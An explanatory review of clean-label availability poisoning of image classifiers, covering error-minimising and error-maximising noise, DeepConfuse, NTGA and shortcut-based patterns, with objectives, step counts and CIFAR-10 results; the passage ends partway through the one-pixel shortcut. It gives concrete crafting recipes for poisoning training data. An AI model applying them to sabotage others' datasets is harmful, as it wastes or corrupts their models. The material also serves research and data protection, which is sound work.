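# Clean-label data poisoning attacks on image classifiers: label-guided and label-free designs

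## How correctly labelled images can spoil a classifier

A clean-label availability attack makes a set of images useless for training a classifier without mislabelling any of them. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person hardly notices. A classifier trained on the altered images recognises them almost perfectly but fails on ordinary ones. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from. People can also alter their own images this way to stop strangers from training on them, and images altered for this purpose are usually called "unlearnable examples".

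### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs labelled images and a measure of error, normally the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

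Training accuracy is the share of training images that the finished classifier gets right. Test accuracy is the same share for images it never saw, which is what matters in use. The two are usually fairly close because both sets of images come from the same source. An availability attack makes them diverge because only the training images contain the perturbations.

The layers before a network's final layer turn an image into a vector of numbers, called its representation. In InceptionV3, a widely used network, this vector has 2,048 entries. The final layer only draws straight boundaries between classes in this space, so recognition depends mostly on the representation. A network can also learn representations without labels. In contrastive learning, it receives two altered views of each image, such as different crops or recolourings, and training moves the representations of the two views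 closer together and those of different images further apart. Labels are used only afterwards, if at all, to fit a linear classifier to the frozen network's output, a test known as a linear probe.

### Neighbouring attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines availability poisoning as an attack that indiscriminately lowers performance on all samples, and clean-label poisoning as one in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. The attacks discussed here meet both definitions. Other authors call them indiscriminate, delusive or generalization attacks.

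Label flipping is a cruder method with the same aim. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, illustrate it with a classifier for dogs and parrots. The attacker relabels some dogs as parrots and some parrots as dogs, which shifts the boundary between the classes to the wrong place. The attacker needs many wrong labels to do much damage, and anyone who looks through the data can see them.

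Targeted poisoning can also be clean-label, but it aims to misclassify a single test image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, altered one training image so that its representation was close to that of a chosen test image from the other class. The victim kept a pretrained network and retrained only the last layer, on dogs and fish. The network misclassified the chosen image in all 1,099 trials, while overall test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. A backdoor attack teaches the network to respond to a trigger, such as a yellow sticker that makes it classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Without the sticker, the classifier works as before. An availability attack aims to lower general accuracy, which both of these attacks try to preserve.

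### Who controls what

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual threat model, which defines what each side knows and can do. The attacker can perturb the training images but does not know the victim's network architecture, random starting parameters or training routine. The victim trains a new network from scratch on the perturbed images, and the attack succeeds if that network has low accuracy on clean images. Fowl and colleagues call this a "completely black-box setting", which slightly overstates the attacker's ignorance, because the attacker has every image the victim will train on.

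The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, so they train a surrogate model of their own and compute the perturbations against it, relying on them to affect the victim's network too. They often do, because networks of different designs trained on similar data tend to be sensitive to similar patterns.

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the same situation from the data owner's side, with tighter limits. The defender, who fills the attacker's role, has only a portion of the training data, cannot interfere with training, and cannot change the images after releasing them. The last limit is severe in practice, because whoever collects the images can wait for better training methods. The experiments relax the first limit for most datasets, using the entire training set to compute a separate perturbation for each image. Fowl and colleagues object that a social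 media company never has the whole set at once, because it receives its images one after another.

Most studies let the attacker perturb 100% of the training data. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, defend this as realistic for an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it. The other reason is that mixing in a modest share of clean images restores most of the victim's accuracy. Cinà and colleagues therefore regard the need to perturb the entire training set as a limit on real attacks. Full perturbation remains the standard test, as *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) notes, although that paper departs from it.

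### Sabotage and protection

The mathematics is the same whether an attacker or the data's rightful owner adds the noise. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two only by intent and warns that a method for protecting privacy can also serve anti-competitive ends.

The two uses differ in what counts as failure. A saboteur needs the victim to deploy the spoiled classifier, or at least waste time on it, and NIST points out that ordinary monitoring of accuracy usually reveals an availability attack. Anyone with a few hundred trustworthy test images would notice. An owner's protection still works if the company that scraped the pictures discovers they are worthless and discards them. It fails only if the company finds a way to train on them.

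Faces are the standard example. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a training set that also held clean photographs of 10,525 others. A network trained on this set recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs of those 50 people showed the same person, because it had learned good representations of faces from the thousands of people whose photographs were clean. The perturbations therefore seem to spoil the final classification more easily than the representation it is based on.

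### The budget, and how to read the accuracies

A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget limits how far the attacker can move each number. With the usual budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. The budget does not limit how many numbers change, so the attacker can alter all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel image from CIFAR-10, the dataset of small photographs used in most of this research.

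Huang and colleagues, following earlier work on adversarial images, treat noise within 8/255 as imperceptible. Fowl and colleagues call half that amount "almost imperceptible", so the 8/255 limit is best treated as a common standard rather than a finding about human eyesight.

The size of the noise has very little effect on its own. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise within the 8/255 budget to every CIFAR-10 training image, test accuracy fell from 94.56% to 90.52%. Any further drop that an attack causes comes from the pattern of its noise.

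That pattern may be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image, or class-wise, with one perturbation shared by all images of a class. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need 50,000 sample-wise patterns or ten class-wise ones. Class-wise noise takes less work to make, and the owner can add a finished pattern to new images of the same class. But it is easier to detect, because the same pattern recurs in thousands of images.

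The reference point for accuracy is chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are of equal size. A classifier that answers "frog" to every picture scores 10%, and one that guesses at random scores 10% on average. A victim with 10% test accuracy has therefore learned nothing usable about clean images. A lower score means that the classifier picks the right class less often than a guesser would, which takes some systematic confusion. Chance is 1% with 100 equal-sized classes and 50% with two.

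### The two-level problem

What the attacker wants can be written down exactly. Let $x_i$ be the training images, $y_i$ their labels and $\delta_i$ the perturbation added to image $i$. Let $f$ be the victim's network with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ the source of clean images and $\epsilon$ the budget. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

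$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The second line describes the victim's training, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the perturbed images. In the first line, the attacker chooses the perturbations within the budget that give the trained network the highest average loss on clean images. In practice, the attacker estimates this average from the available clean images. The problem is difficult because the perturbations affect this loss only through a complete training run.

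Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network. To improve the perturbations by a single gradient step, the attacker would have to train a network fully and then differentiate back through every update. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), a targeted attack that meets the same obstacle, looks ahead only two updates, instead of the roughly 100,000 in a full run of its CIFAR-10 experiments. It does so partly to reduce computation and partly to avoid fitting the perturbations exactly to one simulated run. Such perturbations may fail on the next run, because the victim starts from random parameters and sees the images in a random order, and the attacker can know neither. For the same reason, *MetaPoison* averages over 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training.

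In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) still call the full form of their two-level problem intractable, and they too simulate a few updates at a time.

Practical methods are therefore heuristics. Each solves an easier substitute problem in the hope that the solution also works well on the real one. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes nearly all data poisoning this way. Some substitutes shorten the training run, as above. The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack of 2021 replaces the network with an idealised one that has infinitely wide layers and whose behaviour during training follows a known formula. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) review the attack's later history in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. Other methods drop the second level and compute noise that raises or lowers a surrogate's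 loss on the training images themselves.

A plausible heuristic may work poorly. TensorClog (2019) is designed to stall the victim's training by making the gradients vanish. In a comparison by Fowl and colleagues, victims trained on its images still reached 84.24% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, not far below the accuracy with random noise. The only way to find out whether a heuristic works is to train victims on the images it produces and test them.

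The labels $y$ appear in both lines of the problem, so the obvious substitutes use them too. Label-guided designs use the images' labels in their crafting procedure, while label-free designs do not. Both are clean-label attacks because neither changes a label.

### From support vector machines to DeepConfuse

Poisoning attacks predate deep learning's success with images. NIST traces them to a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, followed in 2008 by one on spam filters. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) developed the two-level approach. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its optimal solution shifts smoothly when a training point moves slightly, and the paper derives a formula for that shift. The attacker can therefore compute which way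 to move a poison point to raise the error on held-out data, take a small step, update the solution and repeat. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, adding a single poison point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

This was not a clean-label attack. The added point began as a copy of a training image with its label flipped, and the changes to it were not tightly limited to keep them hidden, so a 7 labelled as a 1 visibly straightened towards a 1. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) counts it among the earliest unlearnable examples. That is accurate as a description of the optimisation, but the changes were hardly disguised.

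The idea proved hard to apply to neural networks. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated the victim's training with a limited number of gradient descent steps. The method worked on simple models but failed on deep ones, and they concluded that neural networks are harder to poison than other learners.

DeepConfuse, the method that Feng and colleagues published in 2019, gave reason to doubt that. It allows small changes to every training image rather than to only a few poison points. A second network, the noise generator, takes an image and produces a perturbation within the size limit. The generator is trained using a surrogate classifier, which stands in for the victim and is itself trained on the perturbed images. At each recorded stage of the surrogate's training, the procedure simulates one more update on perturbed images, measures the updated surrogate's loss on clean images,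 and adjusts the generator to raise that loss. This is repeated 500 times, each time with a new surrogate that starts from random parameters. DeepConfuse is label-guided throughout because it uses the labels both to train the surrogate and to measure its loss on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, test accuracy dropped from 77.28% to 28.77%, still well above chance. On two classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it dropped from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the budget was three times as large, at a tenth of the full range. The noise also harmed networks with architectures other than the surrogate's. The method's main drawback was the time needed to train the generator, which Fowl and colleagues put at five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

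## Using labels in the loss: error-maximising and error-minimising noise

DeepConfuse is slow because training its noise generator requires training one surrogate after another. Two papers from 2021 introduced much faster methods that compute the noise directly from a surrogate's loss on the training images. Huang and colleagues choose noise that lowers this loss, while Fowl and colleagues choose noise that raises it. A network trained on images with either kind of noise misclassifies most clean images. This shared result is surprising at first, since one method makes the training images easier to classify and the other makes them harder.

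### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues look for noise that makes each training image as easy to classify as possible. Their surrogate $f'$ has parameters $\theta$, and the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f'(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The inner minimisation finds the noise for each image, and the outer one trains the surrogate on the perturbed images. Both levels lower the same loss, so the attacker can alternate between them. In the attacker's real problem the two levels conflict, because the victim lowers the loss on perturbed images while the attacker tries to raise it on clean ones. The min-min formula does not include clean test images, so it does not guarantee that the victim will fail on them.

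For CIFAR-10 the surrogate is ResNet-18, a widely used network with 18 layers. It first receives ten ordinary parameter updates on the images with their current noise. The procedure then holds the surrogate fixed and goes through the training set, revising the noise on each image by projected gradient descent:

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f'(x'_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

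Here $x'_t$ is the perturbed image after $t$ steps. For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the direction of change that would raise the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then moves any value that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to a tenth of the budget, or 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 255. If a higher red value keeps lowering the loss, a red value of 120 reaches 128 after ten steps and stays there.

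Each round applies 20 such steps to every image. The rounds continue until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed training images. The whole computation takes about 60% as long as training a network normally.

Ten updates per round is very little training. Huang and colleagues say that the surrogate's updates have to be limited for the noise to be effective, but they don't explain why. The likely reason is that a well-trained surrogate already classifies the images by their content, so its loss would be low without any noise and the gradient steps could reduce it only slightly.

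Every stage requires the label $y$. The surrogate's updates use it to compute the loss, the gradient steps use it to determine which class the noise should favour, and the stopping rule uses it to count errors.

In the class-wise form, the label also decides which pattern an image receives. The procedure adds the current dog pattern to a picture of a dog, takes a single gradient step, and uses the updated pattern for the next dog picture. Taking one step per picture keeps the pattern from fitting any single picture too closely. Huang and colleagues computed the patterns from 20% of the training images and added them to all 50,000. They also stopped sooner, once the surrogate's error fell below 10%, and needed about a tenth of the normal training time.

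Huang and colleagues found that adding sample-wise noise to every training image cut ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%. Class-wise noise cut it from 94.95% to 16.42%. The noise also worked on other architectures, though VGG-11, an older design, still reached 29.00% with the sample-wise form. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, accuracy was 14.81% with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise, a wider gap than on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to keep knowledge out of models, report a similar tendency across the literature. Error-minimising noise often has the advantage when a whole class shares one pattern, whereas error-maximising noise usually works best sample-wise.

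An owner can also protect a single class. When Huang and colleagues added class-wise noise only to the bird images, the network misclassified almost all clean birds but still recognised the other nine classes. The patterns can come from other images. Huang and colleagues computed patterns on ImageNet and matched its classes to those of CIFAR-10 by appearance, using the Siamese cat pattern for cats and the zebra pattern for horses. Victims trained on CIFAR-10 with these patterns reached around 10% accuracy. The owner of the CIFAR-10 images then needs their labels only to pick a pattern for each image.

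### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues start from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make an already trained network misclassify them. Attackers normally use such images to fool a finished classifier. Fowl and colleagues use them as training data instead and call the method adversarial poisoning. They first train a surrogate $F$ on the clean images in the ordinary way, then keep its parameters $\theta^*$ fixed while they compute the noise:

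$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

The surrogate no longer changes, so the optimisation has no second level. Each image's noise depends only on that image and the surrogate, so the attacker can process images one by one as they arrive. The attacker takes 250 gradient steps, using the same update as Huang and colleagues but with the sign reversed.

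This procedure uses labels twice, first to train the surrogate and then to compute the gradient steps that move the image away from its class. The attacker can avoid labelling data for the surrogate by downloading a pretrained network, as Fowl and colleagues did for ImageNet.

The objective above is untargeted. It pushes a picture of an aeroplane away from "aeroplane" without fixing where it ends up. A class-targeted version fixes the destination:

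$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big),$$

where $g$ pairs every class with a different one and uses each class once. On CIFAR-10, $g$ moves three places along the list of classes, so that the surrogate classifies the altered aeroplanes as cats. The altered aeroplane still carries the label "aeroplane".

Training on the noise from Fowl and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25% with untargeted noise and 7.25% with class-targeted noise, both worse than chance. Four other architectures trained on the untargeted noise scored between 6.11% and 10.98%. With half the usual budget, class-targeted noise was clearly more effective, reducing accuracy to 23.79%, compared with 40.14% for untargeted noise.

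The difference was largest on the full ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% with untargeted noise and to 1.45% with class-targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise pushes most images towards a few of the 1,000 classes, so it has little connection with the original label and the victim can ignore it. They also found that the strength of the untargeted attack depends on its random starting noise. Some runs were much weaker than others, and the published figures, including the 6.25%, come from one of the better runs.

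These results contradict an earlier finding. Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise, using 20 gradient steps against a trained ResNet-18, and found that the sample-wise form did not stop a network from learning. This led them to try error-minimising noise instead. The most obvious difference between the two studies is the number of steps. In the tests by Fowl and colleagues, ResNet-18's accuracy was 76.35% with a one-step attack, 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100, and 6.25% with 250.

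The attack succeeds with 250 steps and failed with 20, but the number of steps may not be the only reason. If one step already lowers the victim's accuracy by 18 percentage points and 50 steps bring it close to chance, 20 steps should have done visible damage. An unlucky starting point could partly explain why they didn't. Another difference is that Fowl and colleagues randomly altered the images while computing the noise, but in a variant with a different optimiser, leaving out the alterations raised the victim's accuracy only from 6.17% to 6.96%.

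### Why opposite objectives both work

Huang and colleagues say their noise works by leaving the network nothing to learn. Training changes parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and an image whose loss is almost zero produces almost no gradient. Some of their results fit this account. A ResNet-18 trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 84.30% accuracy, and adding the other four-fifths with sample-wise noise raised that only to 86.85%.

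The account cannot explain error-maximising noise, which makes the surrogate's loss as high as possible, and it does not predict accuracy below chance. A victim does learn something from such images. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 victim correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images, but only 6.16% of the same images without the noise.

The two objectives are less opposed than their names suggest. "Maximising" and "minimising" refer to the loss of a surrogate, not to the victim's loss on clean images. Error-maximising noise uses a fixed surrogate already trained on clean images, while error-minimising noise uses one that learns from the perturbed images as the noise changes. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) writes both objectives in the same notation, which shows that the class-targeted version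 of error-maximising noise is also a minimisation. It lowers the loss for the wrong label $g(y)$, whereas error-minimising noise lowers the loss for the right label $y$. In both cases the noise adds features that a network associates with some class.

Fowl and colleagues tested this idea by relabelling, a technique that Ilyas and colleagues had introduced in 2019. They kept the perturbed images and replaced each label with the class that the surrogate assigned to the image after the attack. For example, they labelled an aeroplane "cat" if the surrogate now classified it as a cat, although a person would still see an aeroplane. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 6.25% under the original labels. Using the surrogate's full class probabilities instead of a single label gave 75.69%.

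The perturbed images therefore contain a great deal of usable information about the ten classes, but it is paired with the wrong labels. Relabelling the images does not fully restore accuracy, since a victim trained on clean data scored 94.56%. The victim cannot use relabelling as a defence, because the new labels come from the attacker's surrogate and the victim would need clean data to build a similar one.

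The victim might also learn something from the surrogate's labels alone. To check, Fowl and colleagues used the same surrogate to label photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained on those scored 30.19% on CIFAR-10, so the labels alone can explain only part of the recovery. In another test, they relabelled class-targeted images and removed every photograph of a cat from the training set. The victim still recognised clean images of cats, although cat features had appeared in its training data only as noise on images of other things.

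This also explains accuracy below chance. A victim trained on aeroplane images with added cat features learns to connect those features with the label "aeroplane", so it classifies clean cats as aeroplanes. Fowl and colleagues found that victims of class-targeted noise confuse exactly the classes that the attacker had paired. They also found that the method fails if the surrogate has learned to resist adversarial examples, in which case ResNet-18 kept 81.79% accuracy. Such a surrogate relies on features that small changes cannot easily imitate, so it is hard to add another class's features through gradient steps.

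Error-minimising noise adds features to a picture of a dog that the surrogate associates with "dog". The label matches both the picture and the noise, and the victim can reach a low training loss from the noise alone. A test by Huang and colleagues suggests that it does. They added the class-wise pattern of a different class to clean test images. If at least 80% of the training images had carried such patterns, the victim assigned roughly three-quarters of these test images to the pattern's class. Ordinary test images have no pattern, so the victim has learned little that helps classify them, and its accuracy falls towards chance but not below it. Even random patterns, one for each class, have some of this effect. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also cite earlier work in which a linear classifier could sort both kinds of noise by class.

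Error-maximising noise can still reduce accuracy much more than error-minimising noise. When the victim used contrastive learning followed by a linear probe, Wang and colleagues measured 41.5% accuracy with untargeted error-maximising noise and 89.0% with error-minimising noise, compared with 91.3% with clean training data.

### DeepConfuse's learned generator

DeepConfuse has a different procedure, but its noise carries the label in the same way. Let $\theta_i$ be the surrogate's parameters at a recorded stage and $\xi$ those of the generator $g_\xi$. The trial update of the surrogate and the change to the generator that Feng and colleagues then make are

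$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha_f\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),y\big),\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi+\alpha_g\nabla_\xi\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big).$$

The label appears only in the two losses. The generator takes only the image as input, so once trained it can produce noise for unlabelled images. To find out what victims learn from this noise, Feng and colleagues tested them on the noise alone. The CIFAR-10 victim predicted the class of the underlying image correctly for 78.57% of the training images and 72.98% of the test images. The generator had no access to the test images' labels, so it must have learned to recognise the classes and encode them in its noise. Feng and colleagues could also choose the victim's mistakes in advance. For handwritten digits, they trained a generator to make the victim classify each digit as the next one up, and this worked on 79.7% of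 test images.

### The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack

The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) of Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, does away with simulated training runs. The formula for its infinitely wide networks gives their predictions at any point in training, averaged over random starting parameters. It needs only a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are from the point of view of that kind of network. Let $K^{n,n}$ hold the similarities among the training images and $K^{m,n}$ those between held-out clean images $X^m$ and the training images. After training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$, the average prediction is

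$$\bar f(X^m;t)=K^{m,n}(K^{n,n})^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K^{n,n}t}\big)\,Y^n.$$

The formula does not contain the networks' parameters. Each prediction is a weighted combination of the training labels $Y^n$, with weights that depend on the similarities between images. Noise on the training images changes these similarities, so the attacker can calculate how every pixel affects the predictions on clean images and take projected gradient steps that raise the loss against the true held-out labels $Y^m$. The attack therefore uses labels twice, as $Y^n$ in the formula and as $Y^m$ in the loss. Zhang and colleagues class NTGA as error-maximising, but it raises the loss on held-out clean images, which is closer to the attacker's goal than the training loss that Fowl and colleagues raise.

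The noise is more effective when it is computed jointly for many images. Yuan and Wu process CIFAR-10 in blocks of 4,000 images, because the matrix calculations for the whole set would take too much computation. When they computed the noise one image at a time, a ResNet-18 victim kept 89.78% accuracy, compared with 39.68% for the full blocks. The results also depend on $t$, the training time assumed for the surrogate. With a convolutional surrogate, $t=8$ worked best and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%. Noise computed for infinitely long training lowered it only to 81.45%, because real victims stop training much earlier. Making the noise took about five hours, while DeepConfuse needed days.

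Yuan and Wu present NTGA as the first clean-label attack of this type designed for an unknown victim. They classify DeepConfuse as a white-box method because it was not designed for an unknown victim, although its noise also worked on unfamiliar architectures. In their 2026 reassessment, Hapuarachchi and Xiong agree that NTGA was first but find that other methods now outperform it. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with each of eight kinds of noise. Its accuracy was 55.32% with NTGA and lower with five of the other seven methods.

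The table compares their figures with earlier ones for the four methods described above. All figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The victim model in the first two columns is a ResNet-18, except that Feng and colleagues used a small network with five convolutional layers.

| Noise | Paper that introduced it | Comparison by Fowl and colleagues | Comparison by Hapuarachchi and Xiong |
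|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 19.93 (Huang and colleagues) | 19.85 | 30.76 (form not stated) |
| Error-maximising, untargeted | 6.25 (Fowl and colleagues) | 6.25 | 76.56 (version not stated) |
| DeepConfuse | 28.77 (Feng and colleagues) | 31.10 | 40.21 |
| NTGA | 33.29 (Yuan and Wu) | not tested | 55.32 |

Error-maximising noise is the strongest of the methods in the middle column and the weakest in the last. The two comparisons differ in several ways that could matter. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's ResNet-50 was pretrained, so it already had useful representations and less to learn from the perturbed images. They trained it at a low learning rate for only 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and give no accuracy for the same network on clean images. They also took the error-maximising images from another group's release, which may not match the favourable run that Fowl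 and colleagues published. They cite one earlier study in which error-maximising noise beat NTGA and another in which it lost. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's ranking is therefore weak evidence about victims that train from scratch, the case for which all four methods were designed.

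## Shortcuts: why noise that predicts the label replaces the image

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed one explanation for error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise, DeepConfuse and NTGA. The noise is a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the training label, and the network learns it instead of the image's content.

Shortcuts also arise by accident. Yu and colleagues cite a network that failed to recognise cows without grass behind them, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes such failures in computer vision, language processing and other fields. In an availability attack, someone plants the shortcut on purpose and makes it too faint to notice.

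The explanation is that the noise on a training image predicts its label, and a network can learn to read the noise more easily than to recognise the object. Clean test images lack the noise, so what the network learned about it doesn't help classify them.

The claim that noise is easier to learn than objects is the hardest to check. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured how far a network's parameters had moved from their random starting values when training accuracy first reached 90%. The parameters had moved much less in training on images with a planted shortcut than on clean ones. Gradient descent tends to settle on a solution near its starting point, so a nearby solution that relies on the noise can stop it from reaching a more distant one that recognises objects.

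### An example with two numbers

Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats using two numbers per image. The content number $c$ is $+1$ if the picture looks more like a dog and $-1$ if it looks more like a cat, and it is right for 90% of images. The other number, $s$, measures how strongly the image contains some faint pattern. In clean images $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, whatever the animal. The label $y$ is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats. The classifier answers "dog" when $ac+bs$ is positive, and training chooses the weights $a$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

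$$\log\big(1+e^{-y(ac+bs)}\big),$$

which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. On clean data the best weights are $a=\ln 9\approx 2.2$ and $b=0$. Accuracy is 90% in training and in testing, and the loss cannot fall below about 0.33, because the content number is wrong for one image in ten.

Now the attacker adds $3y$ to $s$ in every training image. Dog images then have $s=2$ or $4$ and cat images have $s=-2$ or $-4$, so the sign of $s$ always gives the label. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to the averages of $yc$ and $ys$, which are 0.8 and 3. After that step, $b$ is almost four times $a$, and the classifier gets every training image right. As training continues, $a$ levels off near 1.1 while $b$ keeps growing, because a larger $b$ always lowers the loss.

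On clean test images, $c$ and $s$ are each $\pm1$ again, so the larger weight determines the answer. That weight is $b$, the weight on $s$. Since $s$ is unrelated to the animal, test accuracy is 50%, or chance.

The attack fails if the noise is too weak. If the attacker adds only $0.5y$, dogs have $s=-0.5$ or $1.5$, so the sign of $s$ no longer determines the label. Training then ends with $a\approx2.3$ and $b\approx1.2$, and test accuracy stays at 90%.

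The linear classifier in this example fails because clean images vary by chance along the direction it now relies on. The absence of the noise would not be enough to ruin it. If $s$ were exactly zero in every test image, the score would be $ac$, and accuracy would still be 90%. A deep network probably has a further weakness, because it has to learn to compute $c$ from the pixels. Huang and colleagues suggest that this learning may stall once the noise has brought the loss close to zero.

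### Reading the noise without the image

Yu and colleagues tested whether the noise predicts the label by fitting a linear model to the noise alone, giving the noise from each training image that image's label. The model correctly classified 100% of the noise from DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimisation and class-targeted error-maximisation, and 91.5% of the untargeted error-maximising noise. The first four kinds of noise are therefore linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can classify them perfectly. The same kind of model correctly classified only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

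The size of the model doesn't explain the difference, because the clean images have just as many inputs as the noise. Size could have mattered because these are accuracies on the data used for fitting, and a model with thousands of inputs can sometimes fit anything. Yu and colleagues also ruled out ReLU, the activation function used in all the surrogates, as the cause. ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so it might have produced linear noise, but the results hardly changed when they replaced it with the smooth tanh function.

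A linear model can therefore predict labels from the noise, but a victim network might not. Wu and colleagues tested this by moving the noise from one training image to another and counting how often the network predicted the noise's label. With error-minimising noise, a network trained on clean data did so for 9.97% of images, which is chance level, while one trained on that noise did so for 48.97%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* repeats the test with more attacks. The victim predicted the noise's label for 88.96% of images with NTGA, but for only 17.71% with robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to stay effective when the victim trains on deliberately perturbed images.

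The shortcut explanation does not easily account for the last figure. That victim scored only about 23% on clean images, so it had learned little about their content, but it was not classifying by the noise alone either. Perhaps the noise works only in combination with the image it was made for. The 48.97% for ordinary error-minimising noise suggests that this is partly true of that noise too.

### Inventing a pattern for each class

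If the noise only needs to be a readable pattern, the attacker does not need a surrogate network. They can invent a pattern for each class and add it to that class's images. Four attacks do this without computing gradients through a network.

Yu and colleagues build theirs from coloured patches. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, the procedure has these steps:

1. Assign each class a different corner of a cube with 25 dimensions.
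2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner. The points of each class scatter in their own way around the corner, so two dogs get similar patterns but not identical ones.
3. Arrange the point's 25 numbers in a five-by-five grid, and enlarge each number into a block of eight by eight pixels.
4. Crop the result to the size of the image, scale it down and add it.

The label affects the noise only through the choice of corner and scatter. The scaling limits the overall size of the noise, so a typical colour value changes by about 6/255, though individual values can change by more. ResNet-18's test accuracy fell from 94.69% to 13.54% on CIFAR-10, and from 79.7% to 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Making the noise took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor, while error-minimising noise for CIFAR-10 took about an hour on the same machine, which also had a graphics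 processor.

The One-Pixel Shortcut of Wu and colleagues changes a single pixel per image, at the same position and to the same colour throughout a class. For each class $k$, the attacker tries every position $p$ with each of eight extreme colours $\xi$, in which red, green and blue are each either fully on or fully off. That makes $32\times32\times8=8{,}192$ candidates. Let $d(x,p,\xi)$ be the difference between the new colour and the image's own colour at that position, added up over the three channels. The attacker chooses the candidate with the highest value of

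$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_k} d(x,p,\xi)}{\operatorname{variance}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_k} d(x,p,\xi)},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of training images in the class. The chosen pixel therefore stands out strongly and to about the same degree in every image. The label decides which images the search covers and which images receive the result.

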